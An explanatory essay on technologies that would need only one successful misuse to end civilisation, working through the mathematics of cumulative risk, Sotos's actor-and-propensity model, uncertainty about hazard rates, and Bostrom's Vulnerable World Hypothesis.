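# Technologies that need only one successful misuse: attackers, defenders and the weight of existential risk

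## The argument and the terms it uses

Some technologies might let a single successful attack, or a single accident, end human civilisation. As far as anyone knows, none does so yet, though writers on the subject often suggest engineered pathogens as a candidate. Defenders against such a technology would have to stop every attempt for as long as the danger lasted, while attackers would need to succeed only once. This seems to imply that such threats should weigh more than anything else in judging whether attack or defence is ahead, even if each attempt has almost no chance of working. Whether it does is partly a question for security studies, and partly one for decision theory and ethics, which deal with how much a small chance of an enormous loss should count.

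### One gamble a century

Phil Goetz set out a simple version of the argument in 2009. He began with Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. According to a book by Ed Regis that Goetz quoted, some of the bomb's makers had calculated a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and incinerate the Earth, and they went ahead. Goetz supposed that somebody takes one gamble like that every century.

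For the disaster to come in the nth century, humanity has to survive n − 1 gambles and lose the next one. The probability of this is p(1 − p)^(n−1), where p is three in a million. Multiplying each n by its probability and adding the results gives an average wait of 1/p centuries, which is 333,333 centuries or about 33.3 million years. (Goetz had the right formula but made an arithmetical slip and printed 33,777,000 years.) A few very long histories pull the average up, and half of all histories would be over within about 23 million years.

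That is still a very long time, and the essay would be a curiosity if it stopped there. Its real target was the hope that people will give up such gambles as they become more rational. The physicists at Trinity stood to lose perhaps thirty more years of life if the air caught fire. They stood to lose about the same if the war went badly and killed them, which was far more likely. For them, then, the test was a good bet. Goetz concluded that people who each reason well about their own interests will go on accepting tiny chances of ending everything. (He went through several ways of escape, such as settling other planets, and trusted none of them much.)

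He also thought 33 million years was too long an estimate for anyone who believes that change is accelerating. If the pace of events doubles every century, the gambles come closer together and his estimate drops to about 2,000 calendar years. If it doubles every two years, a rate he took from the futurist Ray Kurzweil but did not recommend, the estimate drops to about 40. Recalculating gives closer to 1,800 and 47 years, but the rounding matters much less than the assumed rate of acceleration.

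The origin of the three-in-a-million figure is doubtful. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces it to a 1959 magazine feature in which the writer Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. By her account, the figure was roughly the highest chance Compton would accept before stopping the work, and the calculated chance came out slightly below it.

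Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been such a probability. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe described how the worry arose. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that two nitrogen nuclei in the heated air might collide and react, releasing a lot of energy. Bethe studied the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. Emil Konopinski later did a fuller calculation, but according to Bethe, Compton saw neither calculation. A 1946 report explained that the heated air would always lose more energy as radiation than the reactions put back.

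Bethe objected that probability did not come into it, because the air either can burn in that way or cannot. His objection has some force beyond this one case. But someone who has to decide before the matter is certain needs to act on a degree of belief that the catastrophe will happen, and even a good proof of safety does not reduce that to zero. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why. A report's estimate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance holds only if the report's reasoning is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the two multiply to one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure.

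Physicists on the weapons programme did make a mistake of roughly this kind. Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that they expected the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute. Goetz reasoned in the same way about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Its safety assessors had put the chance of destroying the Earth at no more than one in 10^31, but Goetz preferred something like one in a million, to allow for a mistake somewhere in the argument.

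Such doubts do not accumulate on their own, though. If a nuclear explosion cannot ignite the air, the thousandth bomb test is as safe as the first. Goetz's sum holds only if a new danger appears every century and people know as little about it as they did about the last one.

### An attack that must fail every time

In the discussion after the essay, a reader pointed out that a risk of three in a million is not much to defend against. Goetz had said that real safety meant a risk below one in a million per century. A defence that failed one time in three would cut the risk to that level.

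Goetz answered with a harsher case, in which there is one attack each century with a technology that ends life whenever the attack succeeds. The risk in each century then equals the defence's failure rate, and surviving for a million centuries requires a defence that fails less than about once in a million attacks. At exactly that rate, the chance of surviving a million attacks is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%. For a 95% chance, the defence could fail only about once in twenty million attacks.

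Goetz doubted that any defence would come close. Going by spam filters, he guessed that a defence against a given dangerous technology would stop about half of all attacks, even after both sides had stopped improving. At that rate civilisation would survive ten centuries about one time in a thousand. The reader thought the set-up excessive, and it certainly makes much stronger assumptions than the Trinity version, since it treats every attack as lethal unless somebody stops it, while in the Trinity version nearly every gamble is harmless with no defence at all. The arithmetic is sound in both, so the dispute must be about which one the world will resemble.

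### What the terms mean

An *existential catastrophe* is an event that ends humanity or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. This definition follows Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which takes it from his 2002 paper. It covers extinction, but also outcomes such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that extinction has to be premature to count, since the universe will not support life for ever. She also includes a war or pandemic that leaves survivors but from which advanced civilisation never re-emerges. A pandemic that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would fall outside the definition.

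A *one-success technology* is one that would need only a single successful misuse to cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes an imagined case that comes close, in which five semi-skilled people work for a year and produce a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release. Whether the pathogen qualifies depends on what happens to the survivors. Bostrom was writing about "civilizational devastation", which he defined broadly enough to include the death of 15% of the world's population. A small nuclear bomb that the same five people could build in a year would not qualify, because it might destroy part of a city but would leave most cities unharmed.

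*Period risk* is the chance of catastrophe in a single period, such as a year or a century, and *cumulative risk* is the chance of at least one catastrophe over a long span. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, relates them by a formula in which a risk of r in each of N periods gives a cumulative risk of 1 − (1 − r)^N. A risk of 1% per century therefore gives a cumulative risk of about 63% over a hundred centuries.

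The same facts can look very different in the two forms. Thorstad asks what risk per century would give humanity a one in a hundred million chance of lasting another billion years, a chance that sounds negligible. The answer is under two in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million; the formula gives 1.8.) Many people who estimate the total existential risk for this century put it at 15 to 20%, so the risk would have to fall by a factor of around a hundred thousand to give humanity even that chance.

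*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella. By the same method, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts as a thousand deaths.

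### The five premises

The argument then has five premises and a conclusion.

1. A one-success technology will exist.
2. Many actors will be able to use it, and attempts will recur.
3. No defence is perfect.
4. So the chance of at least one success grows towards certainty.
5. The loss is so great that even a small chance of it outweighs ordinary harms.

Conclusion: such threats should dominate how we judge the race between attack and defence.

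The argument concludes that a defence's average success rate is the wrong measure when its first failure would be final. A spam filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 spam messages is excellent, because the one that gets through does little harm and the filter keeps working. A defence against a one-success technology that stopped the same share of attacks, and faced one attack a year, would last a thousand years on average.

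Premises 1 to 3 are empirical. The first depends on what physics and biology allow, so nobody can settle it by reasoning alone. Bostrom treats his version, which requires only devastation, as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The second premise combines ability with willingness. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) writes E for the number of people, groups or states able to carry out a misuse. P is their propensity, the yearly chance that a given one of them triggers the catastrophe, on purpose or by accident. Bostrom calls the few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He notes that both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons. That is some evidence of willingness to kill on a large scale, but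 seeking such weapons does not imply wanting to end humanity.

Premise 3 is probably too obvious to dispute as worded, but the next step requires a stronger premise. If the risk were 1% in the first century and halved in every century after that, no defence would ever be perfect, yet the cumulative risk would never reach 2%.

Premise 4 is mathematical, and it holds as long as the risk in each century stays above some fixed level, however low. But the mathematics gives no reason to think that the risk will stay above that level.

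The fifth premise is ethical, with some decision theory. Ord and colleagues count the destruction of the Earth as at least as bad as 6.5 billion deaths, the population when they wrote. A three in a million chance of it, to use Goetz's figure again, is then at least as bad as 19,500 deaths. Governments already deal with disasters of that size. Bostrom's 2013 paper also counts the people who would otherwise have lived. A billion people at a time for another billion years comes to 10^16 lives, and three in a million of those is thirty billion. By the same reckoning, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives.

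The difference between 19,500 and thirty billion comes entirely from a view about future people. Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have positive value, that the values add up, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. Greaves lists several grounds for resisting this view. On some "person-affecting" views, which tie the badness of an outcome to the people it is bad for, it is unclear how bad the absence of future generations would be. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering may not treat extinction as bad at all, and some writers think the harm humans do to other animals tips the balance in favour of extinction. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's count must separately agree to multiply a tiny probability by a vast number and act on the product.

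The argument may still depend on this last commitment about tiny probabilities even if catastrophe is nearly certain, as in premise 4, because that near-certainty applies to the cumulative risk over a very long span. Thorstad observes that people alive now have little control over the cumulative risk. They can do something about the risk in their own century and perhaps in the next few. If that nearer risk is almost as small as Goetz first supposed, premise 4 gives them hardly any reason to act, and the case for putting these threats first rests almost entirely on premise 5.

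## How small risks add up over repeated attempts

How quickly the risk in premise 4 builds up depends on the probability q that an attempt causes the catastrophe, assumed here to be the same for every attempt. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, two in a row fail with probability (1 − q)^2, and n in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is the formula for cumulative risk with attempts in place of periods.

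The chance of catastrophe is very nearly nq when nq is small, so doubling the number of attempts nearly doubles the risk. As nq grows, the chance rises more slowly, because a civilisation can end only once. It is about 63% when nq reaches 1 and about 95% when nq reaches 3.

The same formula gives the standard that a defence has to meet. If there will be 10,000 attempts and the highest acceptable combined risk is 1%, then (1 − q)^10,000 must be at least 0.99, so q can be at most about one in a million.

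The defence does not have to achieve the one-in-a-million figure alone, because q accounts for everything that can go wrong for an attacker, including the attacker's own mistakes. If 999 in 1,000 attempts would fail even if nobody opposed them, a defence that stops 999 in 1,000 of the others is enough.

### Counting people instead of attempts

It is awkward to count attempts on a technology that does not exist yet. Sotos counted people instead. His model needs only E, the number of capable actors, and P, their propensity. One actor gets through a year without triggering the catastrophe with probability 1 − P. All E of them do so with probability (1 − P)^E, and they keep it up for y years with probability

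C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey).

This is the earlier formula for n failures in a row, with each actor in each year counting as one attempt. Ten thousand actors make a million such "attempts" in a century, although in nearly all of them the actor does nothing.

Setting C(y) to one half and taking logarithms gives the median survival time, y = ln 2 / (−E ln(1 − P)). When P is small, −ln(1 − P) is close to P, and ln 2 is about 0.7, so the median is about 0.7/(EP). The mean is the area under the survival curve, 1/(−E ln(1 − P)). Since −ln(1 − P) is always a little larger than P, the mean is a little below 1/(EP). Sotos was interested in this limit because the mean lifetime of a technical civilisation is a term in the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy might be sending out signals.

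In one of his cases, 10,000 people could end civilisation and each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year. EP is then one in a thousand, the median survival time is about 700 years and the mean is just under 1,000. In another, a million people have the ability but each has only a one in a billion chance of using it in a given year, or about one in twenty million over a fifty-year career. The number of people multiplied by the yearly chance is the same in both cases, so the survival times are too.

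The Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change, also used a figure of one in a thousand a year for the chance of extinction, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad's work. That rate implies about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

To get a realistic value for E, Sotos searched PubMed, the index of biomedical papers, and found about 180,000 authors with five or more papers in the relevant part of biotechnology. With that many capable actors, the median survival time is 39 years if the propensity is one in ten million, and 385 years if it is one in a hundred million. He concluded that human civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about people's behaviour.

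The model's weak point is its count of authors. Writing five papers does not make someone able to end civilisation, and as far as anyone knows, nobody currently has that ability. PubMed also leaves out people who work in secret or never publish. Any error in E changes the result by about the same factor. If only one in a thousand of those authors would be capable, a median of 39 years becomes nearly 39,000. The model is therefore more useful for showing how E and P trade off than for estimating a date.

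It also treats E as fixed, but E would probably grow as the technology became cheaper and more people learned to use it. If E starts at 10,000 and doubles every fifty years, with P still at one in ten million, the median falls from about 700 years to about 170. If E doubles every ten years, the median is 56 years.

Growth in E also makes it much harder to buy time by improving people's behaviour. With a constant E, cutting P to a tenth multiplies the median by ten, from 700 years to 7,000. With E doubling every decade, the same cut moves the median only from 56 years to 89, because three and a bit more doublings are enough to cancel it. (No population can go on doubling for ever, but 89 years of it would produce fewer than five million capable actors.)

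Cooper (2013) had already made a similar argument with a longer timescale in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*. Cooper argued that every community of organisms that reaches its space-faring age will soon use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everybody. Cooper offered this as an explanation for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy that should have produced many.

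By Sotos's account, Cooper's model gives civilisations a mean lifetime of 8,000 years. If the yearly risk is constant, that mean implies a risk of one in 8,000 a year, or about 1.2% a century. Sotos's yearly risk of one in a thousand comes to about 9.5% a century. The difference matters little to the Fermi paradox, because even with a mean of 8,000 years, only about one civilisation in 270,000 would last for 100,000 years. Sotos calculated that one in 10^24 would last for 80 times the median, because it would have to survive 80 halvings in a row. But the difference between 1.2% and 9.5% matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention this century.

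### Attempts that share a cause

Multiplying the actors' chances together is correct only if those chances are independent, and often they would not be. For example, 10,000 attackers might all use the same pathogen design, which has a 1% chance of working. If it works for one of them, it works for all, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1%, the same as for a single attacker. If the 10,000 attempts were independent, each with a 1% chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

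The attackers' chances in this example all depend on the same unknown fact about the world, just as the risk in every bomb test depended on whether a bomb could ignite the air. Any other shared cause that makes successes cluster similarly lowers the chance of catastrophe for a given average rate of success, because ten successes in the same year do no more harm than one. The chance can never exceed nq, the expected number of successes, however the attempts depend on each other.

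However, the next group might learn from a failed attack what to fix, or someone else might get the idea from it. In that case q rises from one attempt to the next, and a forecast based on the early failures would be too optimistic.

Sotos also assumes that the technology never fails once somebody triggers it. If only one release in a hundred would end civilisation, the yearly risk falls by a factor of a hundred, and a median of 700 years becomes nearly 70,000. On average, 99 releases would fail to end civilisation before one did. People who had lived through even a few of those failures would be unlikely to leave E and P unchanged.

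### Differences between actors and doubt about the rate

Sotos uses one value of P for every actor. This conflates two problems: actors would differ in their propensity, and nobody knows the average. Differences between actors make survival less likely than the model implies, usually by a tiny amount, while uncertainty about the average makes long-run survival more likely, sometimes by a huge amount.

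For a given average risk, differences between actors lower the chance that all of them refrain. If two actors each have a 10% chance of acting in a given year, the probability that both refrain is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If one has a 20% chance and the other would never act, the average is the same but the probability is 80%. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019), a review of the mathematics of trials with unequal probabilities, gives the general result, which Hoeffding proved. For independent trials with a given average probability, the number of successes is most spread out when all the probabilities are equal, which makes the extremes, including no successes at all, more likely.

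With many actors the loss is usually too small to notice. Take 10,000 of them with an average propensity of one in ten thousand. If they are all alike, the chance that everyone refrains for a year is 36.8%. If a hundred of them have a propensity of 1% and the rest have none, it is 36.6%. (Concentration still matters for prevention, since stopping those hundred people would remove the whole risk.)

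The result changes only when somebody's propensity is close to one. If one actor is certain to act and the other 9,999 never would, the average propensity is still one in ten thousand, but the chance of surviving the year is zero. This is why Bostrom's apocalyptic residual matters much more than the average person.

Doubt about the average works differently. Suppose the yearly hazard (the period risk for a single year) is either one in a thousand or one in ten million, and we consider the two equally likely. Civilisation's chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 0.005% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower one, so its overall chance is the average, about 50%. Averaging the hazards first would give a yearly hazard of one in two thousand, and a survival chance of only 0.7%.

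The first calculation is right because only one of the two hazards is real. When some actors are reckless and others cautious, their risks add up, since they all act in the same world. Here, though, the high and low rates are alternative possibilities for a single rate that all actors share. Averaging them gives a middling rate that everyone in the example agrees is not the real one.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out the general case. The title refers to the tendency of some things to have longer futures ahead of them the longer they have already lasted. People often explain this by supposing that such things become more robust with age. Ord shows that it can also happen when the hazard is constant, so long as nobody knows how high the hazard is, because each year of survival is evidence against the higher rates. In the example above, the odds on the higher hazard start at 50%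 and fall to 27% after a thousand years without a catastrophe. (It is disputed whether people can treat their own survival as evidence in this way, given that nobody would be around to observe the alternative. The 50% forecast does not depend on the answer, since somebody could make it at the start.)

In Ord's main example, the hazard is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum K. Averaging the exponential survival curves for all these possible hazards gives a chance of surviving t years of (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which soon becomes almost exactly 1/(Kt) and falls far more slowly than any exponential. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* reports a similar result by Sozou, who was studying why people and animals discount delayed rewards. If the probability of each hazard falls off exponentially as the hazard gets higher, with k as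 the average, then averaging over the unknown hazard gives a survival chance of 1/(1 + kt).

The table compares four beliefs about the hazard that have practically the same average, one in two thousand a year.

| Belief about the yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1 in 2,000 | 95% | 0.7% | about 2 in 10^22 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 in 1,000, all equally likely | 95% | 10% | 1% |
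| Exponential spread around 1 in 2,000 | 95% | 17% | 2% |
| Even odds of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million | 95% | 50% | 50% |

All four agree about the next century. Thorstad's distinction between period risk and cumulative risk is useful here, because doubt about the rate greatly changes the cumulative risk over many millennia but barely changes the risk people face now, so it is no reason to worry less about this century.

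The difference between a fixed risk and an estimated one shows up sooner when the risk is high. The post *a nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* starts from a deliberately high 5% chance of nuclear war each year. The chance of avoiding war for a century is 0.6% if that risk is fixed, but 17% if 5% is a first estimate that forecasters would lower as peaceful years went by. With inputs presented as more realistic, treating the yearly risk as an estimate lowers the risk of war over a century from 76% to 57%.

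This offers only limited comfort. Evidence from survival accumulates only once the technology exists, so the quiet centuries before it are no evidence of how its owners will behave. The uncertainty about the hazard also has to extend all the way down to zero. Ord shows that if the hazard certainly exceeds some fixed level, the survival curve eventually goes back to falling exponentially. In the example with even odds, this happens after some tens of millions of years, when even a risk of one in ten million a year has added up.

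Ord finds that the effect persists if the hazard rises as a power of time, such as its square or cube, but disappears if the hazard rises exponentially. An E that doubles every decade grows exponentially, so being unsure of P would not protect a civilisation for long.

Besides, even the slow curves eventually approach zero, because 1/(Kt) becomes arbitrarily small as t grows. Uncertainty about a constant hazard can delay the near-certainty in premise 4 for a very long time, but premise 4 still holds unless there is some chance that the hazard is exactly zero or will fall.

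### Risks that fall fast enough

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asked what it would take for anything to last for ever, whether a species, a civilisation or the data on a hard drive. If the hazard in each period falls towards zero quickly enough, the chance of lasting for ever is above zero.

If the risk is 10% in the first century and halves in every century after it, the chances of surviving each century are 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on, and the chance of surviving all of them is about 81%. Eubanks used a slightly different sequence, in which each century's chance of survival is the square root of the one before, which gives exactly 0.9 × 0.9. He described such cases by their "years at risk", which is how long the initial danger would have to last to do as much harm as the whole infinite future. When the risk halves each century, the whole future is only as dangerous as about two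 centuries at the starting level.

The chance of surviving for ever is above zero if and only if the hazards add up to a finite total and no single hazard is 100%. This is because 1 − h is very close to e^(−h) when a hazard h is small, so multiplying the chances of survival amounts to adding up the hazards. The halving risks meet this condition, since 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on never exceeds 20%.

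Even a falling risk is certain to end civilisation eventually if it falls too slowly. Suppose the hazard is 10% in the first century, a half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The sum of these hazards grows without limit, though very slowly. Civilisation would have about a 47% chance of lasting a thousand centuries, a 24% chance of lasting a million, and no chance of lasting for ever. If the hazard fell with the square of time instead, to a quarter of its initial level in the second century and a ninth in the third, the sum would be finite and the chance of surviving for ever would be about 84%. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) find that the total stays bounded if the risk falls faster than one over time, and otherwise grows without limit.

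Whether real hazards will fall like that is an empirical question. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) assume that the hazard depends on the level of technology, and conclude that a catastrophe is avoidable only if the world is on course to keep getting safer. If the present level of technology carries any risk, freezing it there for ever makes the sum of the yearly risks infinite. They imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might well be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. The 2025 version of the paper criticises earlier studies for treating stagnation as perfectly safe.

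One of their examples can be applied to Sotos's model. In it, technology raises the hazard in proportion to (1 + t)^k, while safety measures lower it in proportion to 1/(1 + t)^2. The hazard then changes as (1 + t)^(k − 2), and its sum is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is above 1. In Sotos's model, E corresponds to technology and P to the safety measures. The number of people able to end civilisation (E) could therefore rise without limit and civilisation would still have a chance of surviving for ever, provided that propensity (P) fell fast enough to more than make up for the rise. So premise 4 needs the stronger premise that the sum of the hazards is infinite.

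Some risks meet the condition more simply, because people face them only once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate the risk of developing a technology from the risk of living with it. If developing a technology carries a 10% chance of disaster and having it carries none, the chance of surviving for ever is 90%. When many people have a technology that needs only one successful misuse, the risk comes from living with it and lasts as long as people have it.

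Sandberg and Armstrong studied keeping copies as a way to reduce the hazard deliberately. If each copy has a chance μ of being destroyed in a given period, and the copies are independent, the chance of losing all N in that period is μ^N. Somebody has to replace the lost copies and keep adding new ones, but surprisingly few are needed. Eubanks considered a hard drive with a 50% chance of failing each year. If its owner adds one more independent drive every year and rebuilds any that fail, the data has about a 29% chance of lasting forever, and most of the danger comes in the first few years. Sandberg and Armstrong proved that the number of copies can grow even more slowly than this, with the logarithm of time.

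For a civilisation, the copies would be something like separate settlements, which are difficult to keep independent. In both papers, the chance of surviving for ever returns to zero if any constant risk threatens all the copies together. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to dominate in practice. They also mention that a large collection of backups might itself tempt terrorists. A comet's path doesn't depend on how many settlements there are, but somebody who wanted to end humanity would plan to attack all of them.

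The size of the constant risk matters a great deal. Suppose that the 10% risk halves every century until it reaches one in a million per century, and then stays there. Premise 4 is again true, strictly speaking, and catastrophe is certain in the end. But civilisation would have about an 81% chance of surviving the dangerous early centuries, and if it did, it would take about 69 million years for the remaining risk to have an even chance of ending it.

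## Technologies that would let one person destroy civilisation

The arithmetic of repeated attempts applies only if somebody eventually invents the dangerous technology, which is Premise 1. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is the best-known discussion of whether that could happen. In it, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mildly harmful or mixed, and a black one is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls, most of them white and none of them black. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since nobody has been especially careful. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

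### The easy bomb

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which atomic bombs are easy to make. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom supposes that a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object would have been enough.

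Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have revealed the secret to each of them. A government could close the physics departments, but the students it shut out would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Somebody might also publish the secret because they sincerely believed openness was safer. Bostrom notes that the risk of a leak accumulates in the same way as the risk from repeated attempts, even if everyone who knows the secret means well.

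Once the method became known, the authorities would have to get rid of glass, batteries or metal. In Bostrom's optimistic version, they ban glass and electricity, pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing the materials, but still lose many cities. In his pessimistic version, rival factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another. The survivors still remember the method, and the danger returns as soon as their descendants relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

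### The hypothesis and its threshold

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point have capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom uses that term for roughly the present state of the world, which he defines by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that over 99% of people strongly oppose. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, so there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Third, actors have diverse motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

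Bostrom sets the bar for devastation well below extinction, at either the death of 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today, and more than double the share who died in the two world wars and the 1918 flu together. He chose this bar because he wanted to know when a danger would justify much more surveillance and some form of world government, and a disaster could justify them even if civilisation could recover from it. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but does not pursue it.

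The lower bar makes the hypothesis easier to believe, but less useful to the argument about one-success technologies. Easy bombs could devastate civilisation, but only through hundreds of people each destroying a city. The destruction of the first few cities would warn the rest of the world, which could then act. A one-success technology might give no such warning. The lower bar also removes most of the support for premise 5, because all future generations are lost only if the survivors never recover. Someone could accept Bostrom's hypothesis and still reject premise 1.

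### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom calls the easy bomb a type 1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still count. A bomb that anyone could build in an afternoon would qualify, and so would Bostrom's much deadlier pathogen, which five people would need a year to make.

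The argument for expecting a residual is that people vary so much. For almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, a small fraction of people would do it, out of hatred or revenge, for ransom, because of a delusion, or just to see what happened. Once one person had done it, everyone else would know it was possible. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter, which would be more than 8,000 people today. This figure is a guess about people who would destroy a city. Far fewer may be willing to kill everyone, including the people they were fighting for.

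Type 2a, or "safe first strike", concerns powerful actors who can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. During the Cold War, submarines were so hard to find that each superpower could expect to retaliate after any attack, which left neither with much to gain by striking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have come through almost unharmed, and fear of the other side could have been enough to start a war. One decision to launch would still have been enough for disaster, but only two actors (E = 2) could have made it, and neither would have needed unusual motives. The risk would have depended almost entirely on what each side stood to gain.

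In type 2b, or "worse global warming", many people each do a little damage, and the total is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions like today's would warm it by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. No single emitter could cause the disaster, and the world could tolerate a few who cheated, so a policy that stopped 99% of the harm would be nearly as good as a perfect one.

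Type 0, or "surprising strangelets", covers discoveries that cause disaster by accident. For example, a physics experiment might start a reaction that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Bostrom considers the chance negligible unless the safety analysis contains a hidden mistake. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Kent (2026) recalls that many colleagues resisted his objections to such analyses in 2000. He pointed out that an upper limit of two in 100,000 on the chance of accidentally destroying the Earth still allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive.

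An accident counts as type 0 only if people would have gone ahead even with perfect cooperation. If the designers of the atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and had known that ten more years of study would settle the question, they might still have tested it for fear that Germany would build one first. Bostrom classifies that case as type 2a, because rivalry would have caused the disaster.

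Type 1 is therefore the only type in which many people could attack and any one of them could destroy civilisation, and this holds only where a single use does extreme damage. In type 0, a single event is also enough, but there is no attacker to stop. The danger comes with the discovery, so people might face it only once.

### Does nature allow it?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap and immensely destructive procedures that would be almost impossible to control. He takes them seriously mainly because the atomic bomb would have seemed absurd beforehand. Two inert lumps of material, each light enough for one person to carry, destroy a city if they come together fast enough. Admiral William Leahy, then the most senior American military officer, predicted that the bomb would never go off, even though he had taught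 physics and chemistry at the naval academy.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains thinly coated in magnesium oxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary ones. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and use the oxygen. Anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong enough spark could start a fire that spread across the sands and consumed everything in its path. Nobody there would suspect that such a fire was possible until they had learned a lot of chemistry, and then starting one would be trivial. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, and the example is no evidence that Earth has a similar weakness. It does undermine the inference that a danger doesn't exist because nobody has seen anything like it.

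A common argument against the existence of easy recipes for ruin is that one would already have happened by chance in the Earth's long history. People make this argument about ice-nine, a fictional kind of ice that freezes any water it touches. Nielsen replies that water molecules can take so many arrangements that billions of years of random motion have tried only a tiny fraction of them. Somebody who understood water well would not search at random. The argument therefore works well for dangers that nature produces often, but is much weaker for anything that requires design.

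The cost of energy would not be much of a barrier either. A kilotonne of explosive yield is a little over four trillion joules, which would cost around $50,000 as wholesale electricity. By Nielsen's estimate, a modern American thermonuclear bomb costs less, about $8,000 per kilotonne. Most people can't build a nuclear bomb because the materials are hard to make, and a new discovery could conceivably remove that kind of difficulty.

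Kent doubts that physics will produce such a technology. He sees no plausible reason to expect a new way of releasing energy, because subatomic physics has given no sign of one since the 1930s and almost no serious theory about what lies beyond present knowledge suggests one. Later in the same essay, defending his own unusual views about quantum theory, he remarks that scientists have always tended to be overconfident in the current paradigm. Rutherford is an obvious example, though in 1933 physicists had known about the neutron for only a year, and they have tested their theories far more thoroughly since. Kent's doubt seems reasonable for bombs but has little bearing on pathogens, which need no new source of energy because they multiply inside their victims.

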